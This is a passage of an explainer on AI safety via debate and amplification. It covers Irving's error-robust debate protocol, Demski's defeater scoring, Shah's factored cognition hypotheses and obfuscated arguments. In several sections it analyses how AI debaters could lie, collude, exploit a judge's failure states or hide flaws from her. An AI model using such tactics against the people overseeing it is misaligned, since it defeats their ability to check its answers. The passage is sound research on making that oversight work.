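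Nobody has measured $c$ for real reviewers. The paper's simulations use a language model as the reviewer and don't follow the scoring rule, but they show what happens when the questions are too hard for the reviewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On hard science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without a change. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was not a useful sign that an answer was right.

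The bound on $c$ must also hold at every point in the review, whatever has happened so far, so an average over many people and questions isn't enough. If the organiser always misreads one kind of requirement, then $c$ is zero whenever she draws one of that kind, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem therefore allows for random slips but assumes that the checker doesn't reliably fail on any question.

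### An opponent who may rewrite some answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) drops that assumption. He allows the person to be reliably wrong about some questions, as long as there aren't too many, and nobody has to know which ones. He wrote the paper for the UK AI Security Institute, whose safety case for debate had identified systematic human error as a weak point.

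In his model the person is a function

$$H : X \to \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ the set of probability distributions over answers. So if we ask Anna a question, we get a random draw from a distribution that belongs to that question. If she is prone to a slip, a little of the probability sits on a wrong answer, and asking again will help. If she makes a systematic error, most or all of it does.

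A large procedure, such as a tree of sub-questions, uses $H$'s answers at many points. The procedure would give a safe result if Anna made no errors, but it is too expensive to run in full, so a debate examines only part of it. Irving assumes that Anna is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$.

The debate has two unequal sides. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that she is wrong. Bob also gets an unusual privilege. He chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to Anna, he may replace her answer with anything he likes. The marked questions may make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions:

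$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(R(x) = 1\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

Letting Bob falsify some of Anna's answers helps protect against her errors. Suppose Alice is defending a false claim and relies on questions that Anna gets wrong. Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. By assumption they fit within his allowance, and once Anna's answers are all correct, the procedure gives a safe result. Irving states that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors.

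Say there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob may rewrite ten answers. If Alice's case for the flood barrier rests on the single answer that chapter 9 describes an outdated design, Bob rewrites that answer and wins. Now suppose she has 21 questions that each bear on the matter independently, and Anna answers all of them in Alice's favour. Bob can reverse ten of these answers, but Alice still has a majority of eleven to ten.

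Asking Anna the same question 21 times would have dealt with random slips, but Bob could have changed all 21 votes by rewriting that question once. Alice needs different questions that Anna wouldn't all get wrong for the same reason.

The rule is rather strict, because Bob may also rewrite correct answers, so Alice can lose even when her claim is true. Suppose her claim is true but all ten of Anna's errors fall among the questions Alice relies on. Bob's ten rewrites bring the number of wrong answers to 20, so Alice needs 41 questions to keep a majority. Many true claims don't have even two independent lines of evidence, let alone 41.

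There is also a practical obstacle. Bob's rule covers every question that could ever come up, so he can't write it down in full. Irving suggests using a copy of Bob as the rule:

1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The organisers save a snapshot of Bob at that moment and call it Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject Anna's answer to a given question.
3. After every reply they reset Cliff to the snapshot, so he can't change his policy as the debate develops. Alice and Bob both know what Cliff will do.
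4. They draw sample questions from $\mu$ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. In a sample of 1,000, a Cliff who keeps to 1% rejects about ten, and one who rejects 3% gives himself away with about thirty.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff has to decide which answers to reject before he has seen any of the argument, which could be very hard. Building up his policy as the debate moves down the tree would be more natural. But Anna may face the same question in different branches, so one can't simply divide the allowance among them. Irving doesn't know how to solve this.

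### One per cent of what?

The rule depends on the distribution $\mu$, and Irving calls his own protocol misleading until someone specifies $\mu$. One candidate is the distribution of questions people normally deal with, and another is the distribution of questions skilled debaters put to the judge. The two can be very different, because debaters may steer towards strange questions that hardly ever arise in ordinary life.

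Suppose Anna is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, all of them about rare floods. A debate over a flood barrier consists largely of questions about rare floods. If Bob's allowance is 1% of the questions in the debate, he can correct only a fraction of her errors. If it is 1% of ordinary questions, he can rewrite everything she says about rare floods. Then Alice can't exploit Anna's ignorance, but she can't establish anything about rare floods either, even when she is right. The organisers can at least observe the distribution of debate questions by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. With either allowance, we still have to assume that Anna is right about the rest.

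Wei Dai made a similar point in the comments. In his example, the person is replaced by an oracle that determines whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If all programs up to some size are equally likely, only a tiny fraction are relevant to the debate, so Bob can change every relevant answer and still stay within his allowance. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

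The same thing happens with Anna's questions if we enlarge the set. With a million equally likely questions, a 1% error rate allows Bob 10,000 rewrites, and Alice needs 20,001 independent questions about one flood barrier. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant his analogy was, and Irving didn't address it in his reply. A narrower distribution would help Alice because Bob would get fewer rewrites, but it would also be harder to be confident that Anna is wrong about only 1% of it. An error rate that is plausible for questions in general may be far too optimistic for questions about rare floods.

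Wei Dai also asked how anyone could find out what $\varepsilon$ is when many of the important questions have no known right answers to compare with Anna's. Irving suggested that a team of experts with plenty of time can sometimes answer more accurately than Anna, and that if we also know $\mu$, comparing their answers with hers gives at least some information about $\varepsilon$. If the experts checked her answers to 299 randomly drawn questions and found no errors, we could be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. But if the experts share Anna's blind spot, as Bowkis and colleagues expect of human reviewers, they will miss some of her errors and the measured rate will be too low.

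His other suggestion was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the system can tolerate, but Anna's real error rate may be higher. For example, the protocol has no guarantee if she is wrong about 3% of questions and Bob may rewrite only 1%.

Roger Dearnaley objected to describing people with a single number. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under stress, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Irving's rule already allows for the worst possible errors within the permitted share, whatever their direction. But in Irving's model, Anna's answers depend only on the question. If a debater can wear her down over an afternoon, her error rate rises during the debate, and a value of $\varepsilon$ measured when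 she was fresh will be too low. Dearnaley would rather have AI systems study how people err and correct for it, though he recognised that these systems would already have to be aligned well enough to want to do that research properly.

The equilibrium result also assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power. A real Bob can only mark sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. If Anna is wrong about everything to do with rare floods, he can describe that in a few words. If her errors follow no pattern he can find, he may be unable to mark them, however few there are. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a proof that, when debaters have limited computing power, some protocols make lying computationally harder than refuting a lie, provided the computation breaks down into steps that a human can judge. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate treat the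 human's judgments as correct by definition, so Anna can't be wrong. When Irving published his protocol, nobody had combined it with limits on the debaters' computing power. His intuition was that something meaningful would survive the combination, but he wasn't confident.

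## Debate before a judge who can be fooled

Irving's protocol protects Anna only if she is wrong about no more than an agreed share of questions. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski sets no limit on how often she errs, but assumes that someone could always explain to her what she got wrong. He wasn't sure that HCH is the right standard for a good answer, or that debate comes close to it, so he looked for a reason to trust debate that doesn't depend on HCH.

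### Explaining what is wrong with an option

Suppose a computer searches millions of flood plans for the one Anna would rate highest. Even if it predicts her ratings perfectly, she can't foresee everything a plan would lead to. The search finds the plan that looks best to her, which may be one whose harms are well hidden. Stuart Armstrong described the extreme case as a *siren world*, a future that seems irresistible to whoever inspects it but is terrible.

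Demski's first premise is that there is always a way to explain to Anna why a bad option is bad. He calls such an explanation a *defeater*. For one of the flood plans, it might be "this would flood the next town". If Anna could reliably get defeaters, she could choose the plan that still looked best after hearing them, and she wouldn't choose anything too terrible.

The premise comes from another post by Armstrong, *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). A hellworld is a world of very low value by our own standards. He first gives a reason to think some hellworlds are indescribable. There are only finitely many things anyone could describe to us, and far fewer they could describe without changing our values. A powerful AI system could presumably build horrors more complicated than any of them.

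But suppose a trustworthy AI system inspects this world for us, and only talks to us in ways that increase our understanding. There must be some procedure for working out our values, or the word "hellworld" would mean nothing. So the system could at least name the value that the world violates and the part of the procedure that this value came from. If it couldn't, Armstrong finds it hard to see how the world could violate *our* values.

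A commenter replied that he knows some works of art are bad but can't explain why in formal language. Armstrong said this was what he feared. Still, someone looking at a bad painting already knows it is bad. The dangerous case is a bad world that looks good, where nobody can say anything to change our minds. Demski considers the premise neither clearly true nor clearly false.

Even if the premise is true, the defeater has to be relevant to the question. Suppose the town asks only how much flood damage the barrier would prevent in an average year. "4 million" may be a good answer, so neither debater gains by mentioning the town downstream. One of Demski's readers pointed out that debate could lead to terrible outcomes this way unless the debaters have a reason to challenge the question itself.

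### Explaining what is wrong with an argument

Armstrong was very sceptical that anyone could get a trustworthy AI system, and thought that anyone who did would probably have solved the whole problem of making AI friendly. Demski has to get his defeaters from systems that might lie. He can't simply train a system to argue against options, because a skilled arguer could persuade Anna to reject almost any option, and there is no independent record of which defeaters are real.

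He therefore adds a second premise, that it is also possible to explain why a bad argument is bad. If a debater talks Anna out of a good plan with a misleading objection, some statement (a *defeater*) would show her what is wrong with the objection. If the debater attacks that statement with another misleading argument, that argument has a defeater too, and so on at every level. He calls an argument dishonest if it is manipulative, meaning that it seems valid to Anna on first reading but isn't. He later said he should have also stated the assumption that honest arguments never have honest defeaters. Honest arguments may still have *pseudo-defeaters*, which are false but convince her at first.

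Demski defends the second premise in the same way as the first, by asking what it would mean for an argument to be indescribably bad. But the second premise demands more of Anna. As one commenter pointed out, she has to understand a description of the flaw and also see that it fits the argument in front of her. Suppose a debater tells her that thirty years of records can't reveal the size of a 500-year flood, because the largest floods may come from a different kind of weather. She can follow this, but she can't tell whether it is true of her river. If the other debater replies that the engineers' method corrects for it, that sounds just as plausible to her. Armstrong's trustworthy system could have told her which debater was right.

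The premise also doesn't limit how long an explanation can be. Another commenter imagined a debater who speaks for ten minutes, an opponent who needs twenty to explain the mistake, and a reply that takes forty. Each speech is convincing, and each explains why the one before it seemed convincing. Anna has only fifteen minutes, so she could not hear all of the first rebuttal.

### Points after every turn

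Demski builds a game from these premises. One debater opens with a proposal, and then the two take turns. The debate stops at random after some turn, or when neither debater has more to say. After each turn, Anna judges only the new contribution, assuming that nobody will defeat it. If it seems to decisively defeat the previous statement, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. A debater who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gets 0 for that turn. The points add up over the whole debate.

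In his example, a person has found $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the person, so the first system has −2 points and the second has +1. The first then replies that a friend called Sally would take the kitten, and that the people at work are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This also convinces the person, so both systems are at −1, and the second concedes. It would have finished with 0 if it had conceded straight away.

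Suppose a debater has a reply that will convince Anna, and the other debater will refute it with probability $r$. If we ignore everything after that, the reply earns on average

$$1 - 2r.$$

Conceding earns 0, so replying pays only if $r$ is less than one half. The debate might also stop before the other debater can answer. If that happens with probability $s$, the average becomes $1 - 2(1-s)r$. With a penalty of only 1 point it would be $1 - (1-s)r$, which is above zero however large $r$ is. If the debate stops after one turn in ten, the averages are:

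| Chance that the other debater would refute the reply | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| 60% | +0.46 | −0.08 |
| 40% | +0.64 | +0.28 |

So with a penalty of 1, a debater should always reply, even with a lie that the opponent would certainly expose, because the debate may stop before that happens. A penalty of 2 makes that lie not worth telling, as long as the debate usually continues. If the debate had a 50% chance of stopping after each turn, the lie would break even.

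Keeping a running score also matters, because if Anna gave a single verdict at the end, a debater who was already losing would have nothing to lose by lying again, and might get the last word. In Demski's game every new lie carries its own penalty, whatever happened earlier. Irving and colleagues had noticed a similar problem. When only winning counts, a losing debater might risk a lie, just as a Go player who is behind may start a risky fight. They suggested graded scores as a remedy.

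They also considered using a different pair of debaters at every step, so that no debater would have a reason to defend an earlier debater's lie. They worried that Anna would then have to judge single statements. An amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but finds it hard to say which moves were mistakes, even afterwards. Under Demski's rules, Anna has to make this harder kind of judgment on every turn.

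If she can do it well enough, the game has an *honest equilibrium*, in which both debaters say only honest things, concede when they have nothing honest to say, and can't gain by switching to lies. Suppose the opponent refutes true objections 20% of the time and false ones 70% of the time. A true objection then scores 0.6 on average and a false one scores −0.4 (ignoring the chance of an early stop), so debaters do better by objecting only to lies. Demski admits that this treats all lies as equally difficult. For the argument to hold in general, honesty would have to score better even when a debater has the easiest lie to tell and the opponent has the hardest truth to get across.

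### What the judge has to take on trust

Irving and colleagues had studied in theory what debate could achieve if the judge were a computer program instead of a person. The program is limited to polynomial time, like Hubinger's idealised person, but within that limit it never makes a mistake.

If one AI system gives this judge an answer and a proof, the judge can settle the questions in NP, the class where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, the judge can confirm that some route through fifty cities is shorter than 2,000 kilometres by adding up the distances along a route it is shown. If both debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate lets the judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe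 that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in the lower half. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, then her count for the upper half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again picks the half with the wrong count, and after twenty splits they are down to one number that Alice counts as prime and Bob doesn't. The judge can then settle the claim about a million numbers by doing some addition and testing whether that one number is prime.

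But the judge never examined the parts that Bob didn't challenge. It accepted Alice's figures for them because an able opponent would have objected to a false one. That inference is reasonable only if at least one debater is honest. Demski doubts that a person should judge this way, especially early in training, when both debaters may be saying false things. He wants Anna to be able to give her honest opinion at every stage, so in his version she judges each claim on its merits, without assuming that the debaters could back it up.

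His judge also has *failure states*, in which she stops doing checks that she is capable of. In a deliberately silly example, an AI system proposes a route through several cities, and the judge could easily add up the distances. But whenever the system uses a word like "democratic" or "peaceful", she approves the route without checking. A system trained to win her approval would learn to say "peaceful" rather than find a short route, so a single turn no longer gives even NP. A second debater can point out that she hasn't added up the distances, and then she does.

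In Demski's version, the extra turns bring the judge back to checks she could already have made. He told Rohin Shah, who raised objections in the comments, that "the pspace capabilities of debate are eaten up by error correction", so Demski claims only NP. He doesn't rule out PSPACE, but he knows of no good argument for it with a judge like this. Shah already took the complexity results only as a guide to how far debate could extend a person's abilities, and he agreed that they don't show that debate is safe on messy questions.

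Another commenter, who had helped design a later set of debate rules, thought Demski was giving up too much. If Anna can't trust the claims that nobody challenged, one bad claim can spoil a large answer, and she would need an enormous number of debates to get a good answer. Demski replied that he had claimed success only for questions whose answers have short explanations. To handle harder questions, one could train debaters until Anna has good reason to trust them on the easier ones, freeze them, and let her consult them while she judges harder debates. Repeating this might eventually let her judge debates about very large questions, but every round would need its own evidence that the debaters are honest.

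PSPACE may be out of reach for other reasons too. The same commenter thought that debaters with limited computing power probably can't help a judge solve problems beyond NP, because of *obfuscated arguments*, where the flaw is hidden among so many steps that neither debater can find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* makes a related criticism of the original theory, which assumed that an honest debater could simulate other AI systems for an exponential number of steps. So Demski's more modest claim gives up less in practice than the gap between the two complexity classes suggests.

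### When both debaters gain by keeping quiet

Vojtěch Kovařík had also described debate as a way of catching hidden flaws in answers and arguments, but he concluded that it must be zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain, and pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing Anna. The debater should point out the flaw if confusion counts as a draw, but say nothing if confusion means that both debaters lose. Kovařík expected other departures from pure competition to have similar effects. Irving and colleagues had the same concern about rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the two could collude on lies that sound consistent.

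Demski accepts the example but doesn't think it counts against his rules, which contain no penalty for confusing the judge. The general worry does apply to them, though. A convincing objection gives one debater a point and takes two from the other, so it lowers their combined score by one. If there is a pseudo-defeater for every statement, and each debater makes three convincing replies, they both finish with −3. Demski compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can gain a little by making the other lose more, except that here a debater can stop the losses by resigning.

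If the second debater resigns at once, Anna hears only the proposal. She would hear the same thing if the proposal were honest and the second debater had no objections. Demski acknowledges that an early concession therefore doesn't show which equilibrium the debaters have reached. Conceding early also gives debaters little practice at exposing lies. Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that has gone back to lying.

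Demski thought that people worry too much about collusion. In his game, each statement's score depends only on Anna's verdict on it and on the next statement, so one could train the debaters to look no further ahead. Systems trained like this on a prisoner's dilemma would defect, unless they somehow developed goals that made them cooperate. But the second debater can have reason to stay silent without colluding. Even if it looks only one statement ahead, it has enough reason to concede when it expects the opponent to refute its objection more than half the time.

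Demski's payoffs would have one clear advantage if researchers could reliably detect when a system is trying to deceive. His game doesn't need a liar, so they could penalise deception in both debaters. He thought that in ordinary debate the second debater is supposed to find a plausible lie once the first has given the best answer, so penalising lies might stop training from making progress. Shah replied that both debaters can be honest if they answer at the same time. Demski called this a significant point that he had missed, but he still suspected that a debater with the worse answer could force a tie on average by arguing until the end.

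### When every argument has a convincing reply

Shah's main objection concerns a lie in the opening statement. Suppose the first debater misleads Anna, and the second knows an honest argument that refutes the lie. If the second also expects the first to answer with a convincing false reply, it does better to concede, and the lie stands. In a zero-sum debate, the second debater would at least have objected. Demski meant his rules to stop a liar from continuing to argue, but in this case they stop the honest debater from objecting. His reply to Shah began, "You're right, that's really bad."

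Shah then argued that no other scoring rule would solve the problem. If honest arguments soon reach a statement to which there is no convincing false reply, the honest debater gets the last word in a long enough debate, so an ordinary zero-sum debate already rewards honesty. But if every statement, true or false, has a convincing reply, then any statement can lose to another, and the game doesn't distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. In that case, however Anna's verdicts are scored, some strategy that is at least sometimes dishonest does just as well as honesty.

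An arithmetic example from Demski shows how a false argument could go on forever. A debater claims that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less than that. If someone challenges 2 + 3 = 6, the debater defends it by claiming that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Each step follows correctly from the next, and the debater never has to state anything that the judge can check directly. Anna can add 2 and 2 herself, but she can't directly check the size of a rare flood. Shah answered that the rules could force debaters to attack specific claims in the opponent's argument, or could explore both arguments, which would take twice as much work. These rules would help when the honest argument ends, but not in Shah's worst case, where no argument ends.

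In that case, Shah expected that either the second debater would concede after the first made a statement, or the two would keep defeating each other's statements indefinitely and whoever spoke last would win. Irving and colleagues had proposed a test that would catch the endless reversals. They would ask for the judge's opinion after different statements, and if it was still changing at the end, debate wasn't working. But the test would not catch a lie that the second debater doesn't challenge.

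Demski conceded in a note added to his post that he gives little argument for preferring payoffs that aren't zero-sum. He had chosen them to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. If a dishonest debater can do that, the judge can't distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and no choice of payoffs will help. Shah gave up his claim that Demski's premises imply weak factored cognition, so the case for debate through defeaters remains a separate argument with its own assumptions.

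They still disagreed about which assumption to add. Shah thinks one must assume that some honest arguments have no convincing false reply. Demski would rather assume only that such replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. He thinks it safest to suppose that, for any claim, some possible text would persuade Anna to reject it, since he has no strong reason to think people are harder to manipulate than that.

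This weaker assumption can't show that honesty is the only equilibrium, because debaters in a true equilibrium would already know all the convincing lies. The argument would have to be that training never reaches those lies. Demski's best version was that honest debaters may become so good at exposing clumsy lies that a slight change towards lying always makes a debater do worse. Training works by slight changes, so a debater could never develop the skilful lies that would win. He thought it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions behind this, and the discussion reduced his faith in debate. A stronger debater would also presumably be better at finding lies, so the protection might fail when Anna needs it most.

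The UK AI Security Institute's summary of Buhl's safety case still lists "good human input" as a requirement for debate, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and "exploration guarantees" (assurance that training has tried enough of the possible moves). For Demski's weaker assumption to hold, training has to explore well enough to find the honest defeaters before the convincing lies, and Anna, the judge, has to recognise an honest defeater when she hears one.

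## Whether the person must know how to break a question down

Anna may recognise a good argument that she could never have come up with. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah worked out which schemes can succeed despite this limitation. He stated two versions of the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the idea that people can settle hard questions by splitting them into easier ones.

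In the strong version, for every question $Q$, the person can either answer $Q$ correctly on their own or split it into sub-questions and combine the replies into the right answer.

The weak version covers every question $Q$ that has a correct answer $A$. There must be some tree of decompositions that argues for $A$ and meets these conditions:

1. At each leaf, where the splitting stops, the person can verify the answer.
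2. At every other node, the person can verify the answer if they may assume that the answers directly below it are correct.
3. The person never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

So the weak version only needs the tree to exist, while the strong version needs Anna to find it.

In both versions, the splitting has to end somewhere. Anna meets the literal wording of the strong version even if she works out the barrier's total cost from the cost per metre and the cost per metre from the total, because the right answer to either question gives her the right answer to the other. Shah later said that the weak version should probably require a finite tree.

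"Correct" can't just mean "true" either. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of the meal survives. Demski pointed out that "fish" is then the true answer to what Plato ate, but no tree of arguments supports it. Shah replied that by "correct" he meant the answer we would want from an AI system if we knew everything it knows, which here is that nobody can tell.

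### Thirty-one dominoes

Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a plain white 8-by-8 board. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares?

In amplification, Anna has to split this question herself. The obvious way is to go through the squares in order. The domino on the first empty square points either right or down, so she gives each case to a copy, who does the same with the next empty square. This produces a tree with at most $2^{31}$ branches, or about 2.1 billion, each ending with a square that no domino can cover. With enough copies, Anna correctly answers no. On a board of 100 by 100 squares, the tree could have up to $2^{4999}$ branches, a number with 1,505 digits.

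A debater who knows the trick can colour the squares alternately black and white. Every domino then covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. No arrangement of dominoes can therefore cover them all. Anna can check any of these claims in a minute, and the argument also works for the larger board.

Shah concluded that amplification relies on the strong version, because its training signal comes from a person who splits the questions and combines the answers. HCH also relies on the strong version if we want to use HCH as the standard for good answers. Debate needs only the weak version, plus debaters who can find the whole tree. The honest debater states the sub-claims, and the opponent challenges one of them. Each challenge moves the debate one level down, until it reaches a claim that Anna can verify.

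Rafael Harth turned the requirement for debate into a formula. For a judge $h$, he gives every statement a difficulty $d_h$, which measures how hard it is for her to verify, and sets the hardest level she can manage at 1. The first debater picks a tree $T$, and the second picks a path $p$ down to a single statement. Debate can then handle a question if

$$\min_{T}\;\max_{p \in P(T)} d_h(p) \le 1,$$

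where $P(T)$ is the set of paths through the tree, and a path is as difficult as the statement at its end. The first debater wants a tree without any hard leaf, and the second looks for the hardest leaf in it. Each explanation must include the claim that its other parts together prove the conclusion, so the second debater can also attack the reasoning.

Harth found HCH harder to formalise. In one of his toy models, the person looks at 100 randomly chosen explanations of the answer and succeeds if one of them is easy enough. If only one of 10,000 possible explanations is easy enough, she finds it 1% of the time. A debater who can search all 10,000 always finds it. Anna's copies could search more explanations than she can alone, but only if she thinks to ask them.

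Shah noted that the weak version might seem to imply the strong one, since Anna could have her copies try every possible tree. He thought that whether to accept this depends on how one thinks about computing budgets. With no limit, the search must eventually reach the colouring argument. On most questions, a real system would run out of time long before it found such an argument.

### Help that Anna could get without learning

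Anna could start by asking her copies how to approach the problem. Ought describes a thorough version of this called *meta-execution*. Whenever a copy of Anna must decide what to do next, a tree of copies decides for her. The tree receives a task such as "What should someone do in situation #1?", where #1 is a *pointer*, a label that a copy can open to see part of what it refers to. The copies can open it piece by piece, so no single copy has to take in the whole situation. The plan they choose may also work for many situations, because they choose it without looking at most of the details.

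Pointers also let the tree carry out any computation. Each copy does one step of a program, as in Hubinger's proof, but Ought notes that with pointers a copy needs to see only the current position in the machine's memory. Anna could run any existing program that solves her problem, even if she didn't understand it.

William Saunders considered replacing the person's judgement with written rules. In his example, a research team writes down 100 million queries meant to cover all human reasoning. For each one, the team lists the sub-questions to ask and supplies simple code that combines the replies. The "person" in HCH then only looks up entries in a table, so HCH's safety depends on how well the team designed the rules. If each entry took fifteen minutes to write, the table would take about 25 million hours, but every later user could use the same table.

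This moves the problem from Anna to the people who write the rules. To write a good entry for rare floods, at least one of them must know the statistics or have a way to discover them. That is much less demanding than expecting every Anna to know them. But following the table gives up an advantage of free discussion between copies. When people have to explain their reasoning to each other in ordinary language, others can monitor it, and there is some reason to hope that it stays close to how humans think.

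In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano asked how far any such method could reach, since some kinds of reasoning might work but be fundamentally beyond human understanding. He proposed a standard called *ascription universality*, which requires a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. For example, a flood model might have learned a pattern from ten thousand rivers. HCH meets the standard for this model if its answers take into account whatever the model has learned, so that we would trust HCH's answer even after seeing the model's. Christiano believed that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

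Being able to run any program isn't enough for that. A billion Annas could run the flood model by hand, one symbol each, and report its forecast, but none of them would know why the model produced it or whether to believe it. If misleading people served the model's objective, the Annas would reproduce the misleading forecast.

Christiano also doesn't require HCH to explain everything. Suppose a mathematician like Ramanujan has hunches about theorems that keep turning out to be right. HCH may rely on these hunches because they work. But it has to do more than rely on them when they also suggest claims that nobody can check, since a good record on theorems may not carry over to those claims.

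Debate has similar trouble with hunches. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who had tested debate rules with human players, said that debate is good at drawing out explicit, step-by-step reasoning but much worse at handling a rule of thumb that a model uses because it fitted all the training data. Checking the rule in a debate would mean going back through the training data every time it came up.

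### A search needs a test

If Anna's copies do search for a strategy, they need some way to tell when they have found a good one. For adding up lists, they can try each strategy on lists whose totals they already know. Nobody has a list of right answers to questions about a flood that comes once in 500 years, so the test there is whether Anna finds the strategy convincing.

The weak version assumes that this test never fails, since under condition 3 she never accepts anything wrong when the answers below it are right. Suppose instead that one bad argument in a billion would fool her. A search through $10^{15}$ bad arguments would find a million that she accepts. If the search also found a thousand good ones, 99.9% of the arguments she accepted would be bad. A judge who is reliable enough for ordinary questions may therefore be much too unreliable to guide a search, and using copies of her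 doesn't help if the same arguments fool all of them.

If the search returns the strategy Anna rates highest, it has the same problem as the search through millions of flood plans, except that it optimises her way of thinking about floods instead of a plan.

A large tree can also fail even if no step looks wrong to the person taking it. Ought suggests letting copies inspect a record of the whole computation, so that they can notice problems no single copy could see. But if each copy can read only a small part of the record, they have to split up the job of understanding it. Ought calls this a possible bootstrapping problem, because people who could split it up well might not have needed the help.

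### Understanding comes from working on the problem

Harth's main objection to HCH is that people usually find good sub-questions by working on a problem. An expert who already understands a proof can choose the neatest way to present it, but Anna starts without knowing the answer. She may have to try several things that don't help before she finds the hard part.

He illustrates this with a simple model of progress. Suppose each answered sub-question increases a person's understanding by a fraction $c$ of what they already have. After $t$ questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of

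$$f(t) = (1+c)^t.$$

If $c$ is 10% and Anna has time for ten questions, her understanding grows by a factor of 2.6. If someone else gets only a thousandth as much from each question but thinks for long enough to ask 100,000 of them, their understanding grows by a factor of about 22,000. Anna's copies give her excellent replies as long as the sub-questions aren't too hard. But at some level of difficulty, even ten perfect replies aren't enough for her to find a solution, and her copies have the same limit.

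She could ask the copies which ten questions would be best, but Harth expected working that out to be about as hard as solving the problem. People choose each question partly based on the answers to earlier ones, so they can't plan all the questions before answering any. His evidence was mostly his own experience. When he wrote his essays on factored cognition, he began with two questions that turned out to be unhelpful, and he says he would not have realised this without trying to answer them.

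One reply to the model is that workers can pass on what they understand. Ought's simplest scheme after asking one person once is a chain, in which each worker reads the previous worker's notes and adds to them. If notes could carry everything a worker had understood, 10,000 Annas with ten questions each could make as much progress as one person with 100,000. Harth's second objection is that notes can't carry everything, because whatever passes between copies has to fit into text and some skills come only from seeing many examples. Somebody may learn to recognise an unreliable flood record at a glance after a thousand hours of practice, but would find it hard to write a note that teaches a reader to do the same.

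This resembles a long-running argument about what HCH is supposed to imitate. Its defenders often compare it to one person thinking for a very long time. One of them gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. A person with years to spare could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare prices, safety and walks to the shops. Many copies of that person could do the same if each studied one feature of one neighbourhood and passed a summary upwards. A sceptic replied that HCH is more like an infinite bureaucracy in which nobody thinks for long. In the house example, the person knows from the start which features matter and how to compare them. The comparison to one person thinking for a long time is much weaker when most of the work is finding out what matters.

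Shah agreed that the two needn't be literally equivalent. He thought the argument for safety needs something more like the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert can be as capable as an expert. This claim is more useful because one could test it on tasks where experts exist. Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail at roughly this kind of test, in which people with at most thirty minutes each would together solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Before he wrote the essays, he would have said 50 to 60%. A commenter didn't expect Ought to succeed with a small group either, but thought this was little evidence about much larger trees with machine help. In *Capability amplification*, paulfchristiano (2019) was also cautious about his own programme, concluding that making the person more capable looked less tractable than the other research problems he had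 described.

Harth was more hopeful about debate, because the debaters can begin with the best sub-questions. He takes a proof from linear algebra and splits it into seven claims. One of them is

$$\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1 = \left(\lambda + \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac34.$$

If the opponent challenges this claim, a judge who remembers school algebra can settle it without knowing what the rest of the proof is about. Two of the other claims need concepts from the field, which somebody would have to explain to her. Harth guessed that a person needs only a limited set of skills to follow arguments, even if the skills needed to find them may be unlimited. Even so, he gave an idealised form of debate only about a 60% chance of working. He worried that an honest debater might not be able to find the false step in an opponent's argument.

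### When neither debater can find the flaw

Suppose Alice claims that the barrier will hold and supports this with 1,000 technical steps. At least one step is wrong, but Alice doesn't know which. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, perhaps because his own calculation gives a different answer, but he can't find the mistake either. He must challenge one step under the rules. If only one is wrong and he picks at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. If he misses, Anna checks a sound step and Alice wins.

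This is an *obfuscated argument*. The weak version may still be true here, because a tree that Anna could check may exist. But debate also assumes that the debaters can find that tree, and here they can't. Anna can't just distrust every long argument in which Bob finds no mistake, because a correct argument with 1,000 steps would look the same to her.

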